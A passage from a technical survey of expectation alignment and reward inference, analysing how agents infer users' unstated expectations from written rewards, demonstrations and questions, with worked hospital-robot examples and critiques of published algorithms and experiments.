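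Finally, the definitions assume that the user and the agent describe the world in the same states. Mechergui and Sreedharan say they assume this for simplicity, and that the framework still works if each of the user's states corresponds to one or more of the agent's. For example, a nurse may think of "the corridor" where the robot distinguishes three stretches of it. But the framework doesn't cover a user who makes a distinction that the agent cannot. If the nurse minds the robot crossing the sterile room only while surgeons are using it, and the robot cannot tell when they are, her expectation refers to a state that does not exist in the robot's domain.

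## Working out a user's expectations from the reward they wrote

An agent that receives only a reward has to work out what the user expects before it can look for an expectation-aligned policy. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose an algorithm that infers what it can from the reward and asks the user about the rest. It handles expectations that the agent will never enter a given state and expectations that it will visit a given state at least sometimes. The agent must already know the user's believed domain, and the reward must be human-sufficient, meaning that every policy the user anticipates meets the expectations in that domain.

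### What the agent can conclude

Suppose the user expects the agent to follow an optimal policy but doesn't know which one. If the reward is human-sufficient, every policy that is optimal in the believed domain must meet the user's expectations. So the only states the user may forbid are those that no optimal policy visits, and the only states the user may require are those that every optimal policy visits. These candidates include every state the user does forbid or require, but usually others too.

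In the four-by-four grid from the previous section, the user wrongly believes that a wall seals off one corner. In the believed grid, 13 of the 16 squares lie on some shortest routes but not on others, so the agent can rule out that the user forbids or requires any of them. Only the sealed corner could be forbidden, and only the start and the goal could be required. In the actual grid, 19 of the 20 shortest routes miss the corner, so the agent can take one of them without asking the user anything.

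The agent draws these conclusions from the behaviour that the reward produces, not from the numbers in it. The nurse's reward gives 0 to both the corridor and the sterile room, but in the building she has in mind, the robot always passes through the corridor and never enters the sterile room.

### The linear programs

The agent finds both lists with linear programs. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum when the unknowns have to satisfy linear equations and inequalities, and standard software can solve very large ones. Here the unknowns are the occupancies $x(s,a)$. They describe a possible policy only if they balance at every state $s$:

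$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \delta(s,s_0) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\,T(s',a',s)$$

The left side is the state's total occupancy, written $x(s)$ below. On the right, $\delta(s,s_0)$ is 1 for the start state and 0 for every other state, and the sum gives the total discounted arrivals from elsewhere. These occupancies are not multiplied by $1-\gamma$. On the hospital robot's corridor route, for example, the start has an occupancy of 1, the first stretch of corridor 0.9 and the ward 0.656.

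The agent first finds $V^*$, the highest value of $\sum x(s,a)R(s,a)$ in the believed domain. It then tests each state $s_i$, considering only occupancies that balance in the believed domain and achieve $V^*$.

- The agent maximises $x(s_i)$. If the maximum is 0, no optimal policy visits the state, and the agent adds it to the possibly forbidden states, $\hat F$.
- The agent looks for a solution in which $x(s_i) = 0$. If there is none, every optimal policy visits the state, and the agent adds it to the possibly required states, $\hat G$.

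Next, the agent looks for a policy in its actual domain that avoids everything in $\hat F$ and visits everything in $\hat G$. Since there may be no such policy, each requirement has a penalty $d \ge 0$ that measures how far the policy falls short. The agent minimises the sum of the penalties, subject to

$$x(s_i) = d_i \;\text{ for } s_i \in \hat F, \qquad x(s_j) + d_j \ge \varepsilon \;\text{ for } s_j \in \hat G$$

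and to the balance equations of the actual domain. Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number.

If every penalty is zero, the agent follows the policy it has found. Otherwise it asks the user about each state with a positive penalty, either "do I need to avoid this?" or "do I need to visit this?" The agent makes the requirement a strict constraint if the user says yes and drops it if the user says no. It then solves the program again, repeating this until it finds a policy without penalties or discovers that no policy satisfies the confirmed requirements. This process must end in a finite domain, because at worst the agent asks about every state.

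### A correction to the published program

Mechergui and Sreedharan print 0 where the program above has $\varepsilon$, both for the candidate requirements and for those the user has confirmed. Occupancies and penalties cannot be negative, so $x(s_j)+d_j \ge 0$ holds even if the agent never visits $s_j$. A robot that stands still at the start would then have no penalties, because it visits only the start, which cannot be on the forbidden list since every policy visits it. Wherever standing still is possible, the printed program therefore has a solution without penalties, and the agent never asks a question.

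According to their Theorem 2, if some policy respects both lists, the best solution has no penalties. This is true of the printed program, but the guarantee that the agent will meet the user's expectations depends on the converse, that a solution without penalties respects both lists, which holds only if the threshold is positive. The agents in the published experiments did ask questions, so the code probably differs from the printed formula.

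The threshold also must not be too high. At 0.7, the corridor route would fail because the ward's occupancy is only 0.656, and the robot would ask needless questions. The agent can avoid choosing a threshold for the final check by treating it as another unknown, $t$. It maximises $t$ while keeping every required state's occupancy at $t$ or more and every forbidden state's at 0. A suitable policy exists exactly when the largest $t$ is above zero.

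### When the hospital robot has to ask

Suppose the hospital also has a staff lounge that the nurse thinks is a dead end. It actually has a second door onto the ward, so the robot can cross it in two moves, just as it can cross the sterile room. In the building as she pictures it, the corridor is the only optimal route, so the start, the three stretches of corridor, the ward and the final "delivery finished" state may be required, and the lounge and the sterile room may be forbidden.

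If the corridor is open, the robot takes it without asking anything, because this route respects both lists. An ordinary optimiser with the same reward would take one of the short cuts.

Now suppose builders close the corridor. The robot cannot visit any of the corridor's three stretches, and can reach the ward only through a room that may be forbidden. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the solution with the lowest total penalty has the robot wait at the start nearly all the time and only rarely cross one of the two rooms. Five states have positive penalties: the three stretches of corridor, the room it crosses, and the ward. The ward has a penalty because its discounted occupancy is only 0.9 times the room's. Raising the ward's occupancy to the threshold would increase the room's penalty by more than it would reduce the ward's.

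The nurse replies that the robot must reach the ward but need not use the corridor. The next step depends on which room the solution used, because the two rooms tie.

- If it used the lounge, she says that the robot may go there. The robot now has a route without penalties and never asks about the sterile room.
- If it used the sterile room, she says that the robot must avoid it. The robot solves the program again, asks about the lounge as a sixth question and then has its route.

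If she rules out both rooms, the program has no solution and the robot reports that it cannot do the task. With the printed zero, it would have returned a policy, possibly the one where the robot stands still.

Even after the nurse approves the lounge, the program does not distinguish a prompt delivery from a very late one. Going straight through the lounge gives the ward an occupancy of 0.81, but any occupancy above 0.01 leaves the penalties at zero. A simple repair is to choose the policy with the highest written reward among those without penalties.

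Asking only when necessary also has a drawback when the corridor is open. If the sterile room is harmless, the robot never learns that it could do better. The same is true of inverse reward design, although here the robot at least asks when the cautious route is blocked.

### Allowing for imperfect choices

The user may not expect optimal behaviour, so Mechergui and Sreedharan adapt the algorithm in an appendix to their noisy planning function, in which the user expects every policy whose probability is above some threshold. The agent now considers all policies with a high enough value. It also uses a looser rule to build the lists, under which a state may be forbidden if at least one of these policies avoids it, and required if at least one visits it.

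This can greatly increase the number of questions, because the same state can be on both lists. With the 1 percent threshold from the earlier example, the nurse has to allow for the robot standing still instead of taking the corridor. The three stretches of corridor, the ward and the final state are then on both lists, because one anticipated policy visits them and the other does not. No policy can both visit and avoid a state, so the robot has to ask about all five even when the corridor is open.

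The appendix's looser rule doesn't follow from the definition of human-sufficiency. If every anticipated policy meets the user's expectations, the agent can keep the original rule, and considering more policies makes both lists shorter. The looser rule suits a weaker assumption, that at least one anticipated policy meets the expectations but the agent doesn't know which. The printed test for required states also needs correcting. It checks only whether a program has a solution, which is true for every state, but it should check whether any of the high-value policies visits the state.

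### Experiments on grids

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the original algorithm on five kinds of grid, each in four sizes. They created the user's beliefs about the domain by slightly altering the actual domain. The user expected the robot to reach a goal and avoid some randomly chosen squares. The program took the answer to each question from the list of expectations, and no people took part. Each method had 30 minutes per problem.

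Across all the grids, the mean number of questions ranged from 1.4 to 14.25, and the mean time from about 3 to 225 seconds. The table gives the results for the largest grid of each kind. Its last column shows how many expectations a comparison method broke on average.

| Grid | What the user is wrong about | Questions | Time (seconds) | Expectations broken by the comparison method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
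| Walkway, 11×11 | A walkway the robot can use | 14.25 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles, 11×11 | The obstacles | 11.75 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms, 12×12 | Which doors the robot can use | 4.44 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle, 11×11 | Where the different terrain lies | 2.44 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze, 9×9 | Which paths are open | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

Even the highest average, 14.25 questions, covers only about an eighth of the grid's 121 squares. Larger grids did not always require more questions, and in the puddle domain the average was 5 on the 7×7 grid but only 2.44 on the 11×11 grid. The samples are small, however. The paper describes five random versions of each grid size, but five whole numbers cannot average 14.25 or 4.44, so some averages must cover a different number of runs.

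The experiments included two other methods. Minimax-regret querying, which asks the user about possible side effects, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes because it first had to compute a set of policies that grows exponentially. A modified form of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average across the grids.

The second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The modified method took the two lists from the new algorithm, gave a high reward to every possibly required state and a negative reward to every possibly forbidden one, and optimised the result. It omitted the central step of inverse reward design, which is calculating a posterior over rewards. In the hospital, this could fail even with the corridor open. If every state on the required list gives the same reward per move, the robot gets as much reward for standing at the start as for delivering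 the supplies. The modified method also could not ask questions. The experiment therefore mainly shows that asking helps when the lists conflict, and provides little evidence of how the original inverse reward design would have performed.

The new algorithm's record of no violations follows from the assumptions that simulated users always answer correctly and that the agent knows exactly what they believe. If the agent is wrong about a user's beliefs, the method can fail without warning. For example, the robot might wrongly assume that the nurse knew about the door to the sterile room. Under her plain reward, the only optimal route in the believed domain would then pass through the sterile room, so the algorithm would move the room to the required list and the corridor to the forbidden list. The robot would cross the sterile room without asking. The same mistake misleads inverse reward design,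 but that method keeps some uncertainty about the room, while the new algorithm keeps none.

### Recovering a goal from a plan

In their earlier work on goals, Mechergui and Sreedharan also use the plan the user suggests, such as fetching good tea leaves with a ladder the robot cannot climb. The user's full goal must include the stated goal and can contain only facts that the plan would make true in the user's believed domain.

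The robot first checks whether it can make the whole list true in its own way. If so, it is sure to satisfy the full goal and asks nothing. Otherwise it asks about individual facts, starting with those whose answers seem most valuable. Part of this estimate is the probability that a fact $f$ belongs to the full goal $G^*$:

$$p(f\in G^*) \propto e^{-\beta\,|C(\pi^H)-C(\hat\pi_f)|}$$

Here $C$ is the number of actions in a plan, $\pi^H$ is the user's plan, and $\hat\pi_f$ is the shortest plan in the believed domain that achieves both the stated goal and $f$. The weighting is based on the assumption that people rarely take extra steps without a reason. Suppose the user's plan takes six actions and making plain tea takes three. If making tea with good leaves also takes six, wanting good leaves would explain the extra steps, so "the tea has good leaves" has a weight of $e^0 = 1$. Every way of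 making tea uses water, so adding "the tea contains water" to the goal leaves the shortest plan at three actions. With $\beta = 1$, its weight is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05.

A question is also valuable if its answer could settle whether the robot can succeed. If the user insists on a fact that the robot can never make true, the search ends. Calculating the exact value of each question takes a lot of computation, so the algorithm approximates it. In the tea example, the only obstacle is the use of the ladder, so one question about it would be enough. The algorithm asked 4.2 questions on average over ten runs and as many as eight, so the approximation doesn't always put the decisive question first.

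Mechergui and Sreedharan also prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, so no efficient general method for it is known. Their proof gives the user's believed domain an action that achieves the goal at once. The agent must then decide whether it has any plan of its own for that goal, which is an ordinary PSPACE-complete planning problem. The proof allows enough questions to ask about every fact, so the difficulty it establishes comes from planning and not from choosing questions.

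The algorithm was tested on 25 problems from a planning competition, five from each of five domains. One fact was removed at random from each goal, and the simulated user was made too optimistic by deleting some of the conditions and effects that limit the robot's actions. In 13 problems, the robot asked nothing, because it could achieve everything in the final state of the user's plan. In one of the other 12, a problem about lifts, it asked about an average of 6.7 of the 24 candidate facts. But in all five block-stacking problems and three delivery problems, it asked about more than 80 percent of the candidates. Most of the saving therefore came from the initial check rather than from the order of the questions. The only baseline was asking about every candidate fact.

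### When the agent is unsure what the user believes

Both algorithms assume that the agent knows which domain the user believes in. Tulli and colleagues relax this assumption by giving the agent a set of domains the user might believe in. They treat bottleneck states, such as the tourist's river crossing, as candidates for the user's unstated subgoals. The agent collects the bottlenecks from all these domains and tries to visit every one on the way to the goal, asking the user only when it cannot.

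The set of possible domains can be infinite because probabilities can take any value. But whether a state is a bottleneck depends only on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are. The agent can therefore replace each chance outcome with a separate action that always produces it, which leaves a finite number of domains to check. To test a state, the agent assigns a reward for reaching the goal and a larger penalty for visiting the state. If the best policy still has a positive value, some route to the goal avoids the state, so it is not a bottleneck.

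Tulli and colleagues call access to such a set a reasonable assumption, because the agent could include every conceivable domain. But then every state would become a candidate, since for any state one can imagine a domain in which the only way to the goal leads through it. The method therefore reduces the number of questions only if the agent already knows a good deal about what the user believes.

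The agent chooses its questions by solving another MDP. The states record the answers so far, the actions are the possible questions, and each question carries a large penalty. The process ends when the agent can achieve all the confirmed subgoals along with every candidate it has not asked about, or when it cannot achieve the confirmed ones. The best strategy starts with the bottlenecks that the agent cannot visit on any route to the goal. If the user wants one of them, the task is impossible and the questions end. If not, the agent can drop a candidate that it would otherwise have had to ask about later.

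In tests with 20 possible user domains, the agent asked fewer questions on average than one that asked about every bottleneck. In mazes of 16 squares it asked 2.6 instead of 3.9, and in mazes of 64 squares 3.2 instead of 11.6. The benefit depended on the layout, and with four connected rooms and 64 squares, both methods asked 3.2 questions. For the smallest four-room grid, the published table lists 2.0 questions against 3.7 but a reduction of 0 percent, which cannot both be right. Computing time is a more serious obstacle to practical use. Pruning the question-planning problem took more than five minutes for a grid of only 64 squares and made the method at most about 5 percent faster.

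### Tests with people

The version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 adds a study with 54 online participants. Tulli and colleagues asked 28 of them to imagine visiting a museum by way of the port, and the other 26 to imagine ordering coffee with an unstated expectation about the beans. Each participant saw two robots, one that asked about every possible location or action and one that asked a single question chosen by the algorithm. Participants then said which robot they would buy.

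Overall, 68.5 percent chose the robot with one question. The preference was clearer in the museum scenario, where the other robot asked 22 questions. In the coffee scenario, where it asked five, 17 of 26 participants preferred the single question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study is evidence that people dislike long lists of questions, but it does not test whether the algorithm can discover what someone wants, because the researchers wrote both the wishes and the false beliefs into the scenarios.

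Only 68.1 percent of participants' answers matched those that would have led to the best outcome, and on a few questions nearly everyone gave a different answer. Tulli and colleagues take this as evidence that people's picture of a task differs from the robot's. But all three algorithms treat every answer as correct, and a mistaken "no" permanently removes a requirement. If errors were independent and equally likely on every question, all five answers to the hospital robot's first questions would be right only about 15 percent of the time. Some mistakes would be harmless, but a guarantee that depends on perfect answers is much weaker with real users.

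Two recent benchmarks test whether AI agents can notice such mismatches by themselves. In an example from *BASIS* (2026), a user sees an error about a missing software module, misjudges the cause, and makes a request based on that mistake. Carrying out the request does not clear the error, because the agent needs to switch to a different software environment. The benchmark tests identifying the user's belief and finding a solution as separate tasks, and also tests agents that have to infer the belief and then use it. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) covers requirements that users expect but never state. For example, someone who asks for Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment may still want calls from emergency contacts to get through. The agent in the grid experiments had a complete list of states to check, but here the agent has to think of the emergency contacts before it can ask about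 them.

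## How the expectations account explains existing methods and their limits

Mechergui and Sreedharan present expectation alignment as both an explanation of earlier methods and the basis of a new one. One way to test this claim is to ask what each method assumes about the user. What a person writes, does or answers depends on three things the agent cannot observe: what they believe about the domain, how they think the agent plans, and what they expect. Suppose the nurse always takes the corridor when she carries supplies herself. She may want people to stay out of the sterile room, she may not care about the room but think its door is locked, or she may know the door is unlocked but never have worked out that the room is quicker. Her behaviour is the same in all three cases, so a method that learns from it has to make assumptions about some of the unknowns.

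### Side effects as occupancy limits of zero

Some methods accept the written reward as a description of the task and address what else the agent might change while doing it. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, describe the world by features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open. The agent knows that it may change some features and must not change others. It treats the rest as forbidden until the user says otherwise. To plan, it solves a linear program over occupancies, with the constraint that $x(s,a)=0$ in every state where a forbidden or unknown feature has changed. This constraint is an expectation of the form $\langle S_e, =, 0\rangle$, so it translates exactly into expectation alignment.

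In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. On the other routes, the robot opens a door and either moves one of two boxes or takes a longer way around them. The building also has a third box and another door, but the robot doesn't need to ask about these because no optimal route would disturb them, whatever the user allowed.

To find out which features matter, the agent needs the best policy for each combination of permissions. With $n$ relevant features there are $2^n$ combinations, so the amount of computation can grow exponentially. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues begins by allowing everything, notes which features the best policy changes, and then forbids combinations of those features only. It also skips a combination if a best policy it already found under fewer restrictions changes nothing that is now forbidden. In the example,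 the algorithm avoids 11 of the 16 calculations. The number it avoids depends on the layout. In some arrangements of $n$ carpets, $n+1$ policies are enough, while in another the agent needs a policy for half of all the combinations.

The agent then chooses a question about a limited number of features. Its regret is the value it loses by not having asked a different question, and it picks the question with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose the hospital robot knows that the corridor is allowed, may ask about one room, and needs three moves to cross the lounge. The corridor is worth 0.656, the lounge 0.729 and the sterile room 0.81. If the robot asks about the lounge, the worst case is that the lounge is forbidden and the sterile room is allowed, which gives a regret of 0.81 − 0.656 = 0.154. If it asks about the sterile room, the worst case is the reverse, which gives a regret of 0.729 −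 0.656 = 0.073, so it asks about the sterile room. The algorithm of Mechergui and Sreedharan, by contrast, asks nothing when the corridor is allowed.

Mechergui and Sreedharan attribute the failure of minimax-regret querying in their grid experiments, where they marked every feature as unknown, to exponential growth. If each square of an 11×11 grid is a feature, there are up to $2^{121}$ combinations, or about $10^{36}$. This explanation is less convincing for the smallest grid, whose nine squares give only 512 combinations. Recording which of the nine have changed also multiplies the number of states by up to 512, which may explain the rest of the difficulty. The comparison was also a little unfair, because the 2018 method is meant to improve on a safe policy that the agent already has. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by the group behind the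 2018 method, drops that assumption. Its method looks for a safe policy, or a proof that none exists, using as few questions as possible on average, which is much closer to the task in the experiments.

Minimax-regret querying does not use the user's believed domain or planning function. It infers nothing from the reward about what the user minds, which is mostly harmless and has the advantage of preventing wrong inferences. As the previous section showed, the algorithm of Mechergui and Sreedharan sends the robot straight through the sterile room if it wrongly assumes that the nurse knew about the door. Zhang's robot would still treat the room as forbidden until the nurse allowed it, but it would ask more questions and take slower routes.

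The method fails when the user requires something that the written reward doesn't secure, because limits of zero can rule out behaviour but cannot make it happen. A tourist who takes the metro to the museum misses the river without disturbing any forbidden feature. A boat that circles in a lagoon may change nothing on the forbidden list.

### A standard penalty instead of questions

Questions take up the user's time, and some methods avoid them by penalising change in general. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) groups existing approaches into those that redesign the reward, those that constrain the agent's actions and those that minimise deviations from a baseline. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares the agent's situation with a baseline such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The penalty at time $t$ is

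$$d(s_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(0,\; \rho(b_t,s)-\rho(s_t,s)\big)$$

Here $b_t$ is the baseline state, $|S|$ is the number of states, and $\rho(x,s)$ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how quickly the agent could get from $x$ to $s$. The penalty is the average loss of access to other states. A robot that breaks a vase can never return to a state with an intact vase, so the penalty lasts.

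This replaces the user's own expectations with one default for everyone, which is to keep options open. The default works when people mainly worry about irreversible damage. If crossing the sterile room contaminates it for good, the robot can no longer reach any state in which the room is clean. But if the nurse objects only to the robot's presence, and the robot leaves no trace, the penalty is small and the robot may take the short cut. The penalty also applies to irreversible changes that people want. Once patients have used the supplies, nobody can put them back on the cart, so the robot is penalized for the delivery the nurse wanted.

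Penalties also translate less exactly into occupancy limits here, because an agent with a penalty will accept some irreversible change if the reward is high enough, while a limit of zero forbids it whatever the reward. Slides from a talk by Krakovna, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), leave open whether measuring side effects is useful at all, or whether an agent could learn to avoid them with a human in the loop.

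### When the intended reward is enough

Inverse reward design treats the reward as uncertain and the designer's domain as known. It assumes that she can predict fairly well what each reward would make the agent do. According to Mechergui and Sreedharan, recovering the intended reward is enough if it leads to the same occupancies in the believed domain and the actual one. Expectations are limits on occupancy, so behaviour that meets them in the believed domain also meets them in the actual one if the occupancies are the same. The nurse's reward with a penalty of 1 satisfies this condition because it sends the robot along the corridor in both buildings.

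The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. If the real corridor were one move longer than the nurse thinks, the occupancies would differ, but the robot would still reach the ward and stay out of the sterile room. The intended reward only needs to lead to acceptable behaviour in the environment where the agent works.

Methods such as inverse reward design look for a single reward that suits both domains. Mechergui and Sreedharan's Theorem 1 rules out these methods only where no such reward exists, as in the example of the two lifts, so their broader claim that it rules them out is too strong. More often, the problem is that the agent is wrong about the designer's domain, or that the designer mispredicted the agent, as in the boat race.

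### Demonstrators with false beliefs

In imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches a person do the task instead of being given a reward. The relevant planning is the person's own, and researchers usually assume that the person knows the actual domain and acts almost optimally in it.

The hospital example shows what happens when they don't. The nurse thinks the sterile room is locked and carries supplies by the corridor. The robot knows about the door and assumes that she does too. As before, it gives equal prior probability to a harmless room and to one that lowers the value of a route through it by 1, and it expects her to choose a route with probability proportional to $e^{5V}$, where $V$ is the route's value. It therefore expects her to take the corridor 32 percent of the time if the room is harmless and 98 percent of the time if it is not. Her behaviour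 contains no information about the room, but a single trip raises the robot's belief that the room is harmful from 50 to 76 percent, and ten trips raise it above 99.99 percent, so more data makes the mistake worse.

The same false assumption has the opposite effect on a robot that uses inverse reward design to interpret her plain reward. That robot becomes almost certain that the room is harmless.

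Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, try to infer the false beliefs. They assume that a person's actions are nearly optimal in the domain the person believes in, and write $T$ for the transition probabilities of that domain. The chance of each action is then

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \log\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s',a')}\Big]$$

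The person first performs tasks whose rewards the researchers know, and the algorithm looks for the $T$ that makes the recorded actions most likely. It can then hold $T$ fixed and infer unknown rewards in new tasks. One training task is too few, because any behaviour makes sense for someone who believes that every action leads straight to the goal. Several tasks with different goals rule out that explanation. The researchers can also restrict the person's imagined outcomes to those that some action could really produce.

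In a simulated grid, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to learn the rewards of misinformed demonstrators, while the two-step method recovered them accurately. An algorithm that inferred beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. This fits the problem of the three unknowns, since the two-step method supplies one of them.

Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. People played as if gravity were weaker than it was, and the algorithm inferred that they believed the game was slower than it was. A program then used these beliefs to work out where each player was trying to go, and chose the action that would actually take them there. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that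 the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. But the help also cut the lander's average speed by 30 percent, which might make the game easier for anyone. The improvement is therefore only indirect evidence that the algorithm had inferred players' beliefs correctly.

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, come closest to expectation alignment because they study false beliefs about the robot itself. Their Bayesian method infers a person's preferences and beliefs together from ratings of the robot's behaviour. They tested it in simulation and with people misled by the robot's appearance, and report that it recovered the true preferences where earlier methods could get them completely wrong. This need not contradict the poor result for joint inference in the grid, because ratings are a different kind of evidence from demonstrations and a Bayesian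 method starts with a prior that makes some explanations more likely than others. However, the result then depends on that prior.

Recent evidence suggests that the problem also occurs outside such models. Shaheen, summarising work published with West and Zhang in 2026, reports that people's feedback can reflect their beliefs about how an environment works as well as what they want, and that standard reward learning can treat a false belief as a preference.

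### Options the person never considered

Someone may know that an option exists and still not think of it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies robots that are wrong about which options a person was choosing among. In its example, a shopper overlooks a plain packet of peanuts and buys a flashy one that costs more and contains less. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

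Freedman and colleagues simulated a person and a robot on four grids with lava. The person chose the best demonstration from one set of routes, and the robot interpreted the choice as if it came from a different set. The researchers measured the robot's regret relative to a robot that knew the right set, with 24 cases for each kind of error.

| Error in the robot's picture of the options | Mean regret |
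| --- | --- |
| Leaves out some of the person's options, but both sets contain the best one | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person lacked, but both sets contain the best one | −0.04 |
| Adds options the person lacked, including the best one | 0.23 |
| Adds options the person lacked, including the best one, and leaves out some the person had | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the robot often behaved just as well. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. Suppose a person can only choose between two long routes through lava and picks the slightly better one. If every other route in the robot's set is shorter and crosses less lava, the person seems to have picked the worst one. The robot then concludes that they enjoy lava and long journeys, when they actually want to avoid both.

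Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming that the person had many options. This is fairly safe for demonstrations in the hospital, because if the robot wrongly thinks the nurse considered the sterile room, it stays out. The advice doesn't carry over to written rewards, because there the same mistake leads the robot to enter the room.

### How wrong the model of the person can be

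Every method in this section that draws conclusions from behaviour or from a reward needs a model of the person, and no such model is perfect. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that irrational behaviour can even help a robot infer a reward if the robot knows the kind of irrationality. Wrongly assuming that people are nearly rational did far more damage than the irrationality. In one of their grids, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because the other is too far away for them to consider. A robot that assumes the person plans ahead concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

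Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how the error in the inferred reward depends on the error in the assumed model of the person. They prove a worst-case result: for any task with continuous actions, any recorded data and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose true reward is far from the one the robot infers. The proof is contrived, however, because it changes the person's behaviour only at the precise actions in the data, as if someone strongly favoured one exact steering angle but not the angles on either side of it.

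They also prove a more hopeful result. It requires, roughly, that raising the reward for an option never makes a person who already prefers it turn to another. If $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameter and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D, \qquad D \le \frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

Here $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds, and $D$ is the average KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's. The second bound applies when the only error concerns the person's beliefs about the domain. $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\Delta_P$ is the largest disagreement about where any single action leads, on a scale from 0 to 2.

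The second bound is too loose to be useful for the errors that expectation alignment is meant to explain, such as not knowing about a route. If the nurse wrongly thinks a door is locked, $\Delta_P$ is 2, even if she is right about everything else. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound on $D$ is 1,600, far more than the largest possible difference between the two policies. The bound is useful when people misjudge probabilities only slightly.

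Hong and colleagues found that the inferred reward improved steadily as the model of the person improved, including when they used recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander. But in each experiment they had to infer only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. With a more complex reward, there are more ways to mistake a person's false belief for a preference. A small error in the reward also doesn't guarantee good behaviour because, as they point out, some environments amplify small differences between rewards. Skalse and Abate study the same kind of sensitivity mathematically in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). Mechergui and Sreedharan describe the 2022 paper as complementary to their own.

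Their algorithm also needs an accurate model of the user. Even a tiny error in that model can matter, because the algorithm's lists depend on which policies are exactly optimal. Suppose the nurse believes that two corridors are equally long, but that the one passing an isolation ward has a slight risk of delay. She doesn't want the robot near the ward, but writes no penalty because she thinks the other corridor is always a little better. Her reward is human-sufficient. If the agent's model of her beliefs leaves out the delay, the two corridors tie, and the agent removes the isolation corridor from its list of possibly forbidden states. It may then go that way without asking. This would happen even if the risk of delay were minuscule. The looser rule in the appendix, which keeps a state on the list if any nearly optimal policy avoids it, would prevent the mistake, but the agent would ask more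 questions.

### Prediction or redescription

The table sets out what each method assumes about the three unknowns.

| Method | User's believed domain | Planning | Expectations | Fails when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax-regret querying | Not used | Not used | Certain features must not change | The user requires something the reward doesn't secure |
| Relative reachability | Not used | Not used | Keep options open, for every user | The harm is reversible, or the goal is not |
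| Inverse reward design | Known | Known, with some noise in the choice of reward | A reward to infer | The agent has the wrong domain, or the user mispredicts the agent |
| Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | Same as the actual domain | Nearly optimal | A reward to infer | The demonstrator holds false beliefs |
| Reddy and colleagues | Inferred | Nearly optimal in the believed domain | Known in training tasks, then inferred | No tasks with known rewards are available |
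| Gong and Zhang | Inferred from ratings | Fixed by the model of how people rate | A reward to infer | The prior favours the wrong explanation |
| Expectation alignment algorithm | Known | Optimal | Inferred, then checked by asking | The agent has the wrong believed domain |

Much of this restates earlier work in new terms. Zhang and colleagues had already written their limits as constraints on occupancy, and others had identified false beliefs about the domain as a source of error years before. The framework can also be made to fit nearly any failure after the fact, because a user's beliefs, planning and expectations are all hidden. For example, either false beliefs about the game or a wrong prediction of the agent's behavior could explain the boat race, and the framework doesn't determine which.

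The expectations account makes testable predictions once the user's beliefs are established independently. Suppose a person thinks a route is closed, and the agent doesn't know that they think so. The account predicts that the agent will be too willing to use the route if it learns from the reward they write, and too reluctant if it learns from watching them work. It also predicts that side-effect methods will keep missing unstated requirements, such as the river crossing, however many features they track. Mechergui and Sreedharan's experiments don't test such predictions, because the researchers invented the simulated users' beliefs and gave them to the algorithm. A better test would measure what real people believe about a robot before they write its reward, and then predict which of their expectations the robot will violate.

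## Whether there is a true objective behind the reward

Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that it makes no sense to look for a true reward behind the written one. To the user, the reward she wrote is the true one, because it produces the behaviour she wants in the domain as she understands it. They also prove (Theorem 1) that sometimes no reward suits both that domain and the actual one. Defenders of a true reward can answer that the user still wanted something and failed to write it down. The dispute depends partly on what a reward function can express, which is a mathematical question, and partly on whether people want anything definite and stable enough to serve as a standard.

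### What a reward function can express

The most ambitious case for a true reward is the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. If that is right, every user has a true reward, even if the one they write down is badly wrong, and researchers can in principle measure the error in the written reward as regret.

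Abel and colleagues examined the hypothesis by defining tasks without mentioning rewards. They consider three kinds of task:

- a set of acceptable deterministic policies, which a reward captures if all of them are optimal and every other policy is worse
- a partial ordering of policies, which a reward captures if the policies' values follow the order
- a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which a reward captures if their returns follow the order

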